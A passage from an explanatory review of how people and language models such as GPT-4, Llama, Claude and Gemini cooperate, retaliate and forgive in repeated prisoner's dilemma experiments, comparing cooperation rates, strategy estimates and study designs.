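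This defence has two weaknesses. First, one round wasn't enough to show what kind of partner GPT-4 had, and against suspicious tit-for-tat the same policy would have earned 50 points instead of a possible 72. Second, the basic prompt listed what each side could win but didn't tell GPT-4 to maximise its own total. If the goal was for the pair to do well, GPT-4's play lost them 48 of the 148 points that tit-for-tat would have produced.

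The case against GPT-4 is stronger if its nine defections reflect a general unwillingness to forgive. After its partner defects even once, an unforgiving player can never again earn the reward for mutual cooperation, no matter how long the relationship lasts, even if the defection was an innocent mistake. That would be a serious defect in a business partnership or a long negotiation, where misunderstandings are bound to happen.

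But the ten-round game is weak evidence of such a disposition. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it returned to cooperation in round three, as a good partner should in a game with errors. Pal and colleagues describe games with a small chance of ending after each round, and these are stronger evidence against GPT-4. It defected from the first round, before the other player could have betrayed it, even though many rounds were likely to follow. Against a partner willing to return cooperation, that policy earns about 3 points less than mutual cooperation in almost every round, and these games had no known last round to justify it.

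## How do people cooperate and forgive in repeated games?

People cooperate often in some versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and rarely in others. With experience, they learn to cooperate only where it is profitable. They usually punish a first defection immediately if they know it was deliberate, but usually forgive it if it may have been an accident. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which students play for money against anonymous partners and change partners after each game.

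### Games with an open end

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 New York University students play between 23 and 77 indefinitely repeated games each. T was always 50, P was 25 and S was 12. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and the continuation probability was 0.5 or 0.75, with each student playing under only one of the six combinations. The table gives the share of all choices that were cooperative, next to the lowest continuation probability at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation.

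| Reward (R) | Grim trigger threshold | Cooperation at δ = 0.5 | Cooperation at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 10% | 20% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 18% | 59% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 35% | 76% |

This pattern took time to emerge. In the opening round of their first game, 34 per cent of students cooperated at R = 32, regardless of the continuation probability. At R = 40, more of them cooperated in the shorter games (54 per cent) than in the longer ones (37 per cent), the opposite of what theory suggests. The groups then diverged as students gained experience. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium (R = 32 and δ = 0.5), first-round cooperation fell from 29 per cent early on to 5.5 per cent after 110 rounds. A language model that starts each game with an empty history is more like the inexperienced students than the experienced ones.

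The table also shows that cooperation can be rare even when it can be an equilibrium. The game with R = 40 and δ = 0.5 passes the threshold, but only 18 per cent of choices in it were cooperative. The threshold leaves out S, which matters to a player who isn't sure that the partner will cooperate.

GPT-4's payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0 show how this works at δ = 0.8. Against a partner who plays grim trigger, a player expects 40 points from grim trigger and 30 from always defecting. Against a partner who always defects, grim trigger earns 20 and always defecting earns 25. If p is the chance that the partner plays grim trigger, the two strategies are equally good when

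40p + 20(1 − p) = 30p + 25(1 − p),

which gives p = 1/3. A player who puts the chance any lower should defect. Economists call this break-even belief the size of the basin of attraction of always defect. If it is no more than one half, cooperation is "risk dominant", meaning that it is a good bet even when the partner is as likely to defect as to cooperate. With these payoffs, δ has to reach 0.7 for that, well above the 0.4 that equilibrium requires.

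Risk dominance predicts what people learn much better than equilibrium does. As the students gained experience, first-round cooperation fell from 31 to 22 per cent where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and rose from 47 to 71 per cent where it was risk dominant. Even where cooperation was risk dominant, three of the nine groups finished with less of it than they started with.

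A later survey confirms the role of experience on a larger scale. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016; journal version 2018), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the choices of 2,415 people from 15 papers. They estimated that in one typical game, raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increases first-round cooperation by 14 percentage points in a person's first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. People were also 12 points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, even though they were now usually playing someone else. This fits the idea that they were learning how cooperative other people were.

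### Games with a known last round

Backward induction predicts defection in every round of a game with a known end. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017; journal version 2018) tested this in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using games of four and eight rounds and two sets of payoffs, only one of them favourable to cooperation. Each student played 20 or 30 games with the same length and payoffs.

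First-round cooperation rose with experience to nearly 90 per cent in the favourable eight-round game, but soon dropped to about 20 per cent in the unfavourable four-round game. Last-round cooperation became rare in all four versions, especially after the first ten games.

Most students ended up using what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates as long as the partner does, up to some chosen round, and defects from then on. The best reply to a partner who plans to defect from round seven is to defect from round six, so the chosen round should get earlier as people play more games. It did, but slowly in the favourable eight-round game, where the most common round for a first defection (excluding defections in round one) came about one round earlier for every ten games played. When Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated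 1,000 games, some cooperation still remained in the early rounds.

Earlier experiments disagreed about whether experience makes people defect sooner. Embrey and colleagues found that experience has two opposing effects. Novices often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With experience, they learn to cooperate until a chosen round and then defect, which raises early cooperation. They also move that round earlier, which lowers cooperation near the end. A short experiment may capture mostly the first effect.

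They also tested the popular idea that people cooperate in long games because they can't reason backwards through so many rounds. The unfavourable eight-round game and the favourable four-round game had nearly the same break-even belief, about 0.4, so if this idea were right, the longer game should have produced more cooperation. First-round cooperation was mostly between 40 and 60 per cent in both, with no significant difference. More rounds seem to increase cooperation mainly by making mutual cooperation worth more.

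The break-even belief in GPT-4's ten-round game was about 0.17, slightly better for cooperation than the 0.19 in the favourable eight-round game. Experienced people would therefore probably cooperate early in the ten-round game, as GPT-4 did, but most would defect in the last round. GPT-4 still cooperated in the last round against the unconditional cooperator.

Cooperation does not collapse in this way in open-ended games. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), found more cooperation in open-ended games than in finite ones of the same expected length. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked players to predict their partners' moves. The predictions were generally accurate, and players expected behaviour to develop differently in the two kinds of game.

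### Working out which strategies people use

A cooperation rate doesn't show what a player would do after a betrayal. To find out, economists often use the Strategy Frequency Estimation Method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. It estimates what share of a group follows each strategy on a list.

The researcher first lists the candidate strategies. The method assumes that each person follows one of them in every game but makes a mistake in some fraction of rounds, ε. For each person and each candidate, the researcher counts the moves that match the strategy (m) and those that don't (n). If the person follows that strategy, the probability of the observed moves is (1 − ε)^m × ε^n.

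Suppose a partner plays C, C, D, C, C, C and a student answers with C, C, C, D, C, C. Assuming an error rate of 10 per cent, four candidate strategies compare as follows.

| Candidate strategy | Matching moves out of six | Probability of the student's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 6 | 0.53 |
| Always cooperate | 5 | 0.059 |
| Grim trigger | 4 | 0.0066 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0.000009 |

Next, the researcher multiplies each probability by the candidate's share of the group and adds the results to get the overall probability of that student's record. Multiplying these totals across all students gives the likelihood of the whole data set. A computer then searches for the shares and error rate that maximize this likelihood.

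In indefinite games without errors, always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together describe most players in 15 of 17 versions, according to the survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette. The mix depends heavily on the payoffs. In their 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that 92 per cent of players used always defect in the version least favourable to cooperation, and that none did in the most favourable, where 56 per cent used tit-for-tat. People rarely use win-stay lose-shift, although Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, found that simple self-learning algorithms often adopt it.

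Grim trigger is a common human strategy. In another experiment covered by the survey, students specified their own strategies, and in one version 36 per cent chose grim trigger. GPT-4's refusal to cooperate again would not have been unusual among those students.

The method has a serious weakness: it can't distinguish always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger when nobody defects. If the student and the partner in the example had both cooperated in all six rounds, each of these strategies would have matched all six of the student's moves, and the likelihood would be the same however the researcher divided the share among them. A single game with a defection can separate them, because the method assumes that a person keeps the same strategy from game to game. But the more a group cooperates, the fewer such games there are. Anwar and Georgalos give this warning about their own estimates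 for people playing GPT-5.2.

The estimates also depend on the list of candidate strategies, because the share of any strategy missing from the list is assigned to the listed strategy that looks most like it. For the version with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the original estimate with six candidates was 30 per cent always cooperate, 27 per cent grim trigger and 33 per cent tit-for-tat. A later estimate from the same experiment with eleven candidates gave 0, 4 and 21 per cent for the same three strategies. The exact shares are therefore hard to trust, but the overall picture is more reliable, because estimates from moves have broadly agreed with the strategies that students chose when asked.

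### Forgiveness when moves can go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested how people treat possible accidents by having a computer change some of the players' moves. They recruited 384 participants at Harvard and used a continuation probability of 7/8, so games lasted eight rounds on average. In the main versions, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8, so an average game had about two rounds with at least one altered move. Players learned when their own move had been changed but not when their partner's had, so they could never be sure that a partner's defection was deliberate.

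A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the version of the game. With a benefit of 3, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32 per cent of the time. With the larger benefits, they cooperated between 49 and 61 per cent of the time. Two control versions kept the benefit at 8 but lowered the rate of accidental errors from 1 in 8 to 1 in 16 or zero. Overall cooperation was 59 per cent at 1 in 8, 82 per cent at 1 in 16 and 78 per cent without errors, so only the higher error rate visibly reduced it.

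The table compares reactions to defection in the noisy games that could support cooperation with reactions in error-free games, some of which come from earlier experiments.

| | With errors | Without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated right after the partner's first defection | 63–77% | 13–42% |
| Cooperated again right after punishing | 18–33% | 6–28% |
| Used strategies that look back more than one round | 65% | 28% |

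The first row shows immediate forgiveness, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leniency. The difference between games with and without errors is large. Some of it could come from the payoffs and continuation probabilities, which also varied among the error-free games, but the two ranges don't overlap. The ranges in the second row do overlap, so the evidence that errors make people more willing to stop punishing is weaker.

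The second row, which Fudenberg and colleagues call forgiveness, includes both rounds in which the partner was still defecting and rounds in which the partner had gone back to cooperating. It therefore differs slightly from return to cooperation, and it probably understates how readily people cooperate again with a partner who has already resumed cooperating.

Players adapted to errors mostly by waiting longer before punishing. Many used tit-for-two-tats, or a variant that punishes twice after two defections. Others used a patient form of grim trigger that defects permanently only after two or three defections. According to the figures in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, the share of ordinary grim trigger fell from 12 per cent without errors to an average of 5 per cent with them. But no strategy exceeded 30 per cent in any version of the game, and in every version a substantial number of people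 seemed to defect all the time.

Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, and many were also forgiving. Fudenberg and colleagues also had the participants divide money with a stranger and answer questions about their motives. They concluded that people were lenient mainly for strategic reasons, not out of kindness. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, from 2016, which succeeded.

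GPT-4 responded in a similar way to the hint about mistakes. Without the hint, it retaliated immediately, as most people would have.

### Why there is no single human cooperation rate

Across the 32 versions of the game in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, the share of people who cooperated in the first round of their seventh game ranged from 0 to 87 per cent. Even among the one-shot versions, it ranged from 5 to 42 per cent. The 0 per cent figure came from a game with a continuation probability of 0.75, in which cooperation could have been an equilibrium. An average over all these games would mostly reflect which payoffs economists chose.

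The measured cooperation rate also depends on which rounds are counted. In the favourable eight-round game, experienced players cooperated almost 90 per cent of the time in the first round and almost never in the last. The way an experimenter creates an open-ended game also affects how people play. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several methods that gave future payoffs the same weight. Where people expected longer interactions, they defected more and used grim trigger less.

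A figure such as "people cooperate half the time" is therefore meaningless unless we know which game it came from. A fair human benchmark for a language model must use the same payoffs, ending rule and error rate, and count the same rounds. The people should also have a comparable amount of practice, which is harder to arrange because nobody knows how much practice a model's reading about these games amounts to.

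## Do language models cooperate more than people?

Some language models cooperate more than people do in the same game, and others cooperate far less. Several models also respond less than people do to features of the game that should matter, such as the chance of another round. In the strongest comparisons, models play with the same payoffs, ending rule and instructions that human players had. The weakest compare a model's play with a general picture of human behaviour.

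### An early comparison without matching human data

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 (the 70B versions) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in games of 100 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the prompt, the researchers gave the number of rounds, called the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect", and told the model to collect as many points as possible in the long run. Each opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The researchers varied this probability from 0 to 1 and ran 100 games at each value.

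The researchers also checked that the models understood the game. They couldn't judge this from the moves alone, since almost any sequence could be a deliberate choice, so they asked the models about the payoffs, past moves and running totals throughout several test games. Accuracy was mostly between 80 and 100 per cent, but Llama 2 did badly on the totals until the researchers wrote them into the prompt.

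Another check, of how much history the models saw, affected the results more. When Llama 2 saw the whole history of its game against an opponent that always defected, it switched to defection within about ten rounds. It then drifted back towards cooperation, and after round 50 it cooperated almost every time. When it saw only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues used the ten-round window in all their main games, because defection is the only sensible reply to a constant defector. That is reasonable, but it means they chose the setting partly for the behaviour it produced. The other two models played much the same either way.

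The models responded differently as the opponent became more hostile. Llama 3 cooperated in almost every round with an opponent that never defected, but in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds with any other. Llama 2 cooperated often with friendly opponents. Its cooperation dropped steeply when the opponent's cooperation rate fell to between 70 and 60 per cent, and it hardly cooperated once the opponent's rate was below 40 per cent. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It still cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds with mostly hostile opponents, and it never reached full cooperation even with a partner that always cooperated.

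The title's claim applies only to Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, since Fontana and colleagues describe Llama 3 as closer to people. No people played these games, so the human side of the comparison comes from earlier experiments, including the 2011 study by Dal Bó and Fréchette, in which people mostly defected when the payoffs were unfavourable or the game was likely to end soon. Fontana and colleagues treat a hostile opponent as equivalent to such conditions. The two aren't equivalent, because the people in those experiments played other people, who could reward cooperation, and a random opponent can't.

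The claimed difference is also very small against hostile opponents. Strategy estimates matched the models to grim trigger, while people in unfavourable games usually play the strategy of always defecting. Against an opponent that cooperates 40 per cent of the time, grim trigger cooperates for an average of 1.7 rounds before defecting for good, so over 100 rounds the two strategies are almost the same.

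The difference is larger with friendly opponents, because Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 played much like the strategy "always cooperate" and did not retaliate against many defections. Even this much forgiveness may not be unusual by human standards. An opponent that defects at random one time in ten looks like a well-meaning partner whose moves sometimes go wrong, and when people faced accidental errors in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, they usually forgave a first defection too.

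### The same payoffs, with fixed and changing partners

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) tested five small open models: Falcon 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi Mini MoE and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used the payoffs (4, 3, 1 and 0), 100-round length and color labels (blue for cooperation, yellow for defection) of a 2022 human experiment by Eladio Montero-Porras and colleagues. In that experiment, 92 people kept the same partner throughout and 96 had changing partners. The table gives the cooperation rates for people and three of the models.

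| | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28.0% | 50.0% |

Falcon's cooperation rate stayed above 87 per cent in both conditions. Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners supposedly changed, whereas people cooperated more with a fixed partner. Gao and Raffo describe Phi's rate with a fixed partner as relatively close to the human rate, but it was only half as high, at 28 per cent compared with 56 per cent.

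The condition with changing partners doesn't closely match the human one. Gao and Raffo told the model that its opponent would change, removed the history of play from its prompt, and paired it with an agent that had no memory. Phi's higher rate could therefore come from the missing history rather than from being told that its opponent would change. Each model also played only one 100-round game per condition, so the results don't show how much the rates would vary if the games were repeated.

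Qwen's perfect record needs particular caution. The prompt listed blue first, so Qwen may simply have been picking the first option. Akata and colleagues dropped several small models for this habit. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* that the same version of Qwen stayed close to the Nash equilibrium in one-round games.

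The models' scores add no evidence beyond their cooperation rates. With these payoffs, each cooperative move lowers the player's own score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 3. If everyone in a group cooperates 56.1 per cent of the time, the average score over 100 rounds must be 100 + 2 × 56.1 = 212.2, which is the human average that Gao and Raffo report. Qwen's 300 points therefore show only that both sides cooperated every time. A player that always cooperates would score zero against a constant defector.

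### Copying a whole experiment

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, followed an experiment on people much more closely. They copied the instructions, player matching and payoffs (100, 65, 35 and 10) from Dal Bó's 2005 study. Some games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. Others continued after each round with probability 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which gives the same average lengths. The prompt told each model that it was a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and that it would earn a dollar for every 200 points.

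Each session had 24 players, four copies each of GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No two players met twice. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices for people, for all six models combined and for three of the models separately.

| Ending | People | Six models | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 10 | 16 | 38 | 22 | 0 |
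| Two rounds | 10 | 21 | 25 | 38 | 0 |
| Four rounds | 21 | 24 | 31 | 47 | 2 |
| δ = 0 | 9 | 33 | 100 | 31 | 0 |
| δ = 0.5 | 27 | 38 | 100 | 48 | 2 |
| δ = 0.75 | 38 | 38 | 99 | 37 | 1 |

At a continuation probability of 0.75, people and models had the same average cooperation rate to the nearest per cent. But the models differed widely: Claude 3.5 cooperated in almost every round, DeepSeek-R1 in almost none, and GPT-4o at close to the human rate. The matching averages therefore depend on which six models Zheng and colleagues chose. The models' average would have been much higher than people's with more copies of Claude, and much lower with more copies of the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

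People cooperated more when the continuation probability rose from 0.5 to 0.75, but the models' average cooperation rate stayed the same. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if that probability is at least 35/65, or about 0.54, so it can do so at 0.75 but not at 0.5.

A game with a continuation probability of zero is the same as a one-round game, and people treated the two almost identically, cooperating 9 and 10 per cent of the time. The models on average cooperated 33 per cent of the time when the continuation probability was zero and 16 per cent of the time in the one-round game. Most of this gap comes from the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 cooperated 38 per cent of the time in the one-round game and 100 per cent of the time when the prompt described dice that would certainly end the game. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording about the future may have prompted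 cooperation even where there was no future. Each model made only 32 choices in each condition, but Claude 3.5's difference of 20 choices is unlikely to be chance.

Claude 3.5 must also have been forgiving in the open-ended games. It cooperated in 99 per cent of all rounds, although it shared those sessions with models that defected almost every time. Games with a continuation probability of 0.75 last four rounds on average, so it could only have reached that rate by continuing to cooperate with partners that had just defected on it. Its generosity depended on the type of game, however, since it defected in most rounds when the game had a known ending.

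### Twelve games with a random ending

The 2023 version of *Algorithmic Cooperation*, by Kasberger and colleagues, has the widest comparison across payoffs and continuation probabilities. The researchers took their payoffs, including three different rewards for mutual cooperation, from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment and combined them with four continuation probabilities. Pairs of GPT-3.5 players played 250 games for each of the twelve combinations. The researchers told the model that the game would end at random and reminded it in every round, but they always stopped after ten rounds without telling it. The human figures come from several laboratory experiments with the same payoffs and continuation probabilities, some run by Kasberger and colleagues.

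In the table, the first number in each cell is the human cooperation rate and the second is GPT-3.5's, both in per cent.

| Continuation probability | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 / 76 | 21 / 81 | 45 / 75 |
| 0.75 | 19 / 76 | 60 / 80 | 68 / 78 |
| 0.9 | 36 / 79 | 80 / 81 | 89 / 82 |
| 0.95 | 57 / 75 | 83 / 81 | 88 / 81 |

People's cooperation ranged from 8 to 89 per cent, while GPT-3.5's stayed between 75 and 82. A researcher who tested only the top left combination would have found GPT-3.5 over nine times as cooperative as people, but slightly less cooperative if they had tested only the bottom right. Either comparison would reveal little about GPT-3.5, because it played nearly the same way in both games.

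Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Online Appendix for Algorithmic Cooperation*, found no statistically significant effect of the continuation probability on GPT-3.5's cooperation. In the later version of the study, they interpret this as a sign that language models can't maximise long-run payoffs when they are unsure what the other player will do. That is a fair reading for GPT-3.5, but a single model from early 2023 can't support a conclusion about language models in general. GPT-4, from the same developer and the same year, always defected in open-ended games.

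GPT-3.5's steady average came from a mix of strategies. The estimates divide its play among always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift, and no strategy accounts for more than about a third of it in any combination of R and δ. Always defect never exceeds 9 per cent. In the game least favourable to cooperation, with R = 32 and δ = 0.5, always defect has an estimated share of 5 per cent, compared with 92 per cent among Dal Bó and Fréchette's students.

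The comparison is harder to interpret because the human averages cover many games per person, so people had practice, while GPT-3.5 began each game afresh. For the four combinations with the longest games and the two higher rewards, the online appendix gives people's cooperation in their first game as between 66 and 75 per cent. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 81 per cent of the time in all four. So even where experienced people cooperated at least as much as GPT-3.5, beginners cooperated less.

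### How different rules can produce the same average

Even a perfect match between two cooperation rates doesn't mean that the players follow the same rule. Suppose a player cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperated and q after the partner defected, ignoring everything else. When two such players meet, each one's chance of cooperating in the next round depends on how often the other cooperated in the last. Their long-run cooperation rate c therefore has to satisfy

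c = pc + q(1 − c),

which gives c = q / (1 − p + q). Many different pairs of p and q produce the same c. The three players in this table all cooperate 40 per cent of the time in the long run when they play against copies of themselves.

| | Cooperates after cooperation (p) | Cooperates after defection (q) | Long-run rate against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Player B | 70% | 20% | 40% |
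| Player C | 85% | 10% | 40% |

Player A ignores what its partner does, while player C reciprocates strongly and rarely forgives immediately. Against a partner who always cooperates, player A cooperates 40 per cent of the time and player C 85 per cent. Against a partner who always defects, player A still cooperates 40 per cent of the time, but player C only 10 per cent. A researcher could not predict these rates from the average cooperation rate in games between copies of the same player.

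In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) found this problem in practice. Their benchmark was an experiment in which hundreds of people played the game on a network. Each round, a player chose one move and played it against every neighbour. Some people had four neighbours each on a regular grid, and others had 2 to 16 on an uneven network. In control versions, the neighbours changed every round.

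This game differs more from the two-player version than the others in this section do. Its payoffs were 10, 7, 0 and 0, so a player facing a defector got 0 whether it cooperated or defected. That makes cooperation less risky than in a standard prisoner's dilemma.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first tested nine open models on the grid. Cooperation rates varied widely, and Qwen3 32B cooperated the most. The researchers then chose Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average was closest to the human one. This choice guaranteed some resemblance in the averages, so it is more informative to check whether individual players also behaved like people. The table gives average cooperation in per cent, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

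| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) |

Cooperation among copies of Llama 4 fell early and then levelled off, as it had in the human experiment. Average cooperation was within about 10 percentage points of the human level, though lower in three of the four versions of the experiment. But people differed from one another much more than copies of Llama 4 did, except on the uneven network with fixed neighbours. Copies of Qwen3 32B also varied less than people did.

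The researchers simulated players who all cooperated at random with the same probability, set to the human average, to see how much cooperation rates would vary between players by chance alone. In two of the four versions, the spread of rates among these simulated players was closer to the spread among people than Llama 4's was.

Llama 4 also reacted to its neighbours differently from people. On the grid with fixed neighbours, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured how likely a player who had cooperated was to do so again, given the number of neighbours who had also cooperated. Llama 4's probabilities differed from the human ones by an average of 39 percentage points. After it had defected, its response to cooperative neighbours ran in the opposite direction from people's.

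Some participants in the human experiment may have played without a steady strategy, so the researchers also replaced a fifth of the Llama 4 players with ones that chose at random. On the grid, this cut the average error after cooperation from 39 to 25 points. Random players can add some of the missing variety, but they can't make the remaining players respond to their neighbours as people do.

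## How do models from different developers respond to defection?

Most recent language models defect right after their partner defects, whichever company made them. They differ much more in how reliably they return cooperation, whether they cooperate again after punishing a defection, and what they do in the last round. Some of these differences depend on the developer, but successive versions from one developer can differ just as much as models from different developers. Two large comparisons, from 2025 and 2026, seem to rank the developers in opposite orders.

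### Small models in open-ended tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments in 2025. In six of them, one OpenAI model and one Google model competed with ten programmed strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Two of these six used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and four used the newer GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the seventh, the newer pair and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku faced only one another, a random player and "Bayesian", a program that guesses its opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves. All five were small, cheap models, so the results don't describe the three companies' best models at the time.

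Each of the first six tournaments began with two copies of each player. Over five phases, every player met every other, and the successful ones gained copies at the expense of the rest. A player's number of copies grew or shrank with the square of its score relative to the average. A player with two copies normally had to score about 12 per cent above average to gain a third copy.

The table shows how often the newer pair cooperated as matches became shorter.

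| Chance that each round is the last | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

When each round has a 75 per cent chance of being the last, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, and grim trigger can't sustain cooperation. Gemini switched to almost constant defection and grew from two copies to 16 of the 24 players. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and died out after the second phase, although the two models' average scores were close (2.21 and 2.17 points a round).

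GPT-4o mini's 95.7 per cent is weak evidence of forgiveness, because most of these matches ended before it could respond to anything its partner did. There were only six cases in which a partner exploited it and the match continued, and it retaliated in five of them.

Longer matches show more about retaliation. In the seventh tournament, where each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, all three models cooperated about 99 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, but their behaviour differed after either player had defected.

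| Cooperated after | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner alone defected (CD) | 63% | 47% | 9% |
| The model alone defected (DC) | 65% | 32% | 16% |
| Both defected (DD) | 40% | 16% | 15% |

Claude was the most forgiving in both senses of the word, often cooperating right after a betrayal and after its own defection. Each player started with four copies, and Claude still finished with five, compared with six each for Gemini and Bayesian and three for GPT-4o mini.

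Payne and Alloui-Cros call these profiles "strategic fingerprints", but a model's profile changes with its opponents. GPT-4o mini cooperated after 16 per cent of betrayals when it played mostly programmed strategies, compared with 47 per cent here, with the same prompt and the same chance of the game ending. A rare defection by a cooperative opponent and the tenth defection by a hostile one both count as CD, though a player who sees the history can tell them apart.

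The same problem affects a tournament in which the researchers put a random player back into the population after every phase. Immediate forgiveness rose from 16 to 23 per cent for GPT-4o mini and from 3 to 11 per cent for Gemini. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as adaptation to a noisy environment. But the models received only the history of their current match, which did not show how noisy the rest of the population was. More matches against partners that defected only occasionally could have produced the same rise.

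The researchers ran each tournament only once, so chance could easily explain why one model finished with three copies and another with two, but it can't explain a gap as wide as that between 2 and 96 per cent.

### The reasons the models gave

The models had to explain each move before making it, which produced nearly 32,000 short rationales. Two of the competing models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, then classified a tenth of them. Google's models mentioned the length of the game more often than OpenAI's. The rates were 95 and 76 per cent in one of the study's tables, and about 70 and 58 per cent in the breakdown by tournament. In the shortest matches, Gemini mentioned it in 146 of 148 rationales and GPT-4o mini in three of ten.

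OpenAI's and Google's models both retaliated more often after a defection when their rationale discussed what kind of player they faced. OpenAI's models retaliated 76 per cent of the time when it did and never when it didn't. For Google's models, the figures were 97 and 85 per cent.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the rationales are part of how the models decide, rather than explanations added afterwards. The correlations alone are weak support, because a model already inclined to defect might also be more inclined to write about its opponent. Some of the models' errors are better evidence. In one of the shortest matches, Gemini wrongly calculated that the game would last four rounds on average and cooperated, which it almost never did in that tournament. In another, an OpenAI model wrote that both sides had always cooperated, although the random player had just defected, and then cooperated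 itself. A stronger test would be to change the rationale before the model chooses and check whether the choice changes too.

### Twenty-five models in the same games

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models scored fairly alike in games that reward coordination or competitive skill, with coordination rates ranging from 62 to 85 per cent. Their cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

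Sixteen models, most of them cheaper ones, played against one another, against copies of themselves and against fixed strategies, five times per combination. Nine larger models played only against the fixed strategies, once per combination. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 fixed strategies, and the prompt included the number of rounds.

The table lists 17 of the models. The last two columns show how often each model cooperated in the round after its partner cooperated and in the round after its partner defected.

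| Model | Opponents | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed and models | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed only | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Fixed and models | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Fixed and models | 15.1% | 35.0% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Fixed and models | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Fixed only | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
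| GPT-5 Nano | Fixed and models | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Fixed and models | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.3 | Fixed only | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Fixed only | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Fixed and models | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fixed and models | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed and models | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Fixed only | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
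| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fixed only | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Fixed and models | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Fixed and models | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The overall rate pools ten games, only four of which are prisoner's dilemmas, although one of the article's figures labels it as a prisoner's dilemma rate. The others are three public goods games, in which players pay into a shared pot, and one game each about sharing a limited resource, splitting a restaurant bill, and avoiding a crowded bar. The prisoner's dilemmas had the longest list of fixed opponents, so they probably make up most of the larger models' games.

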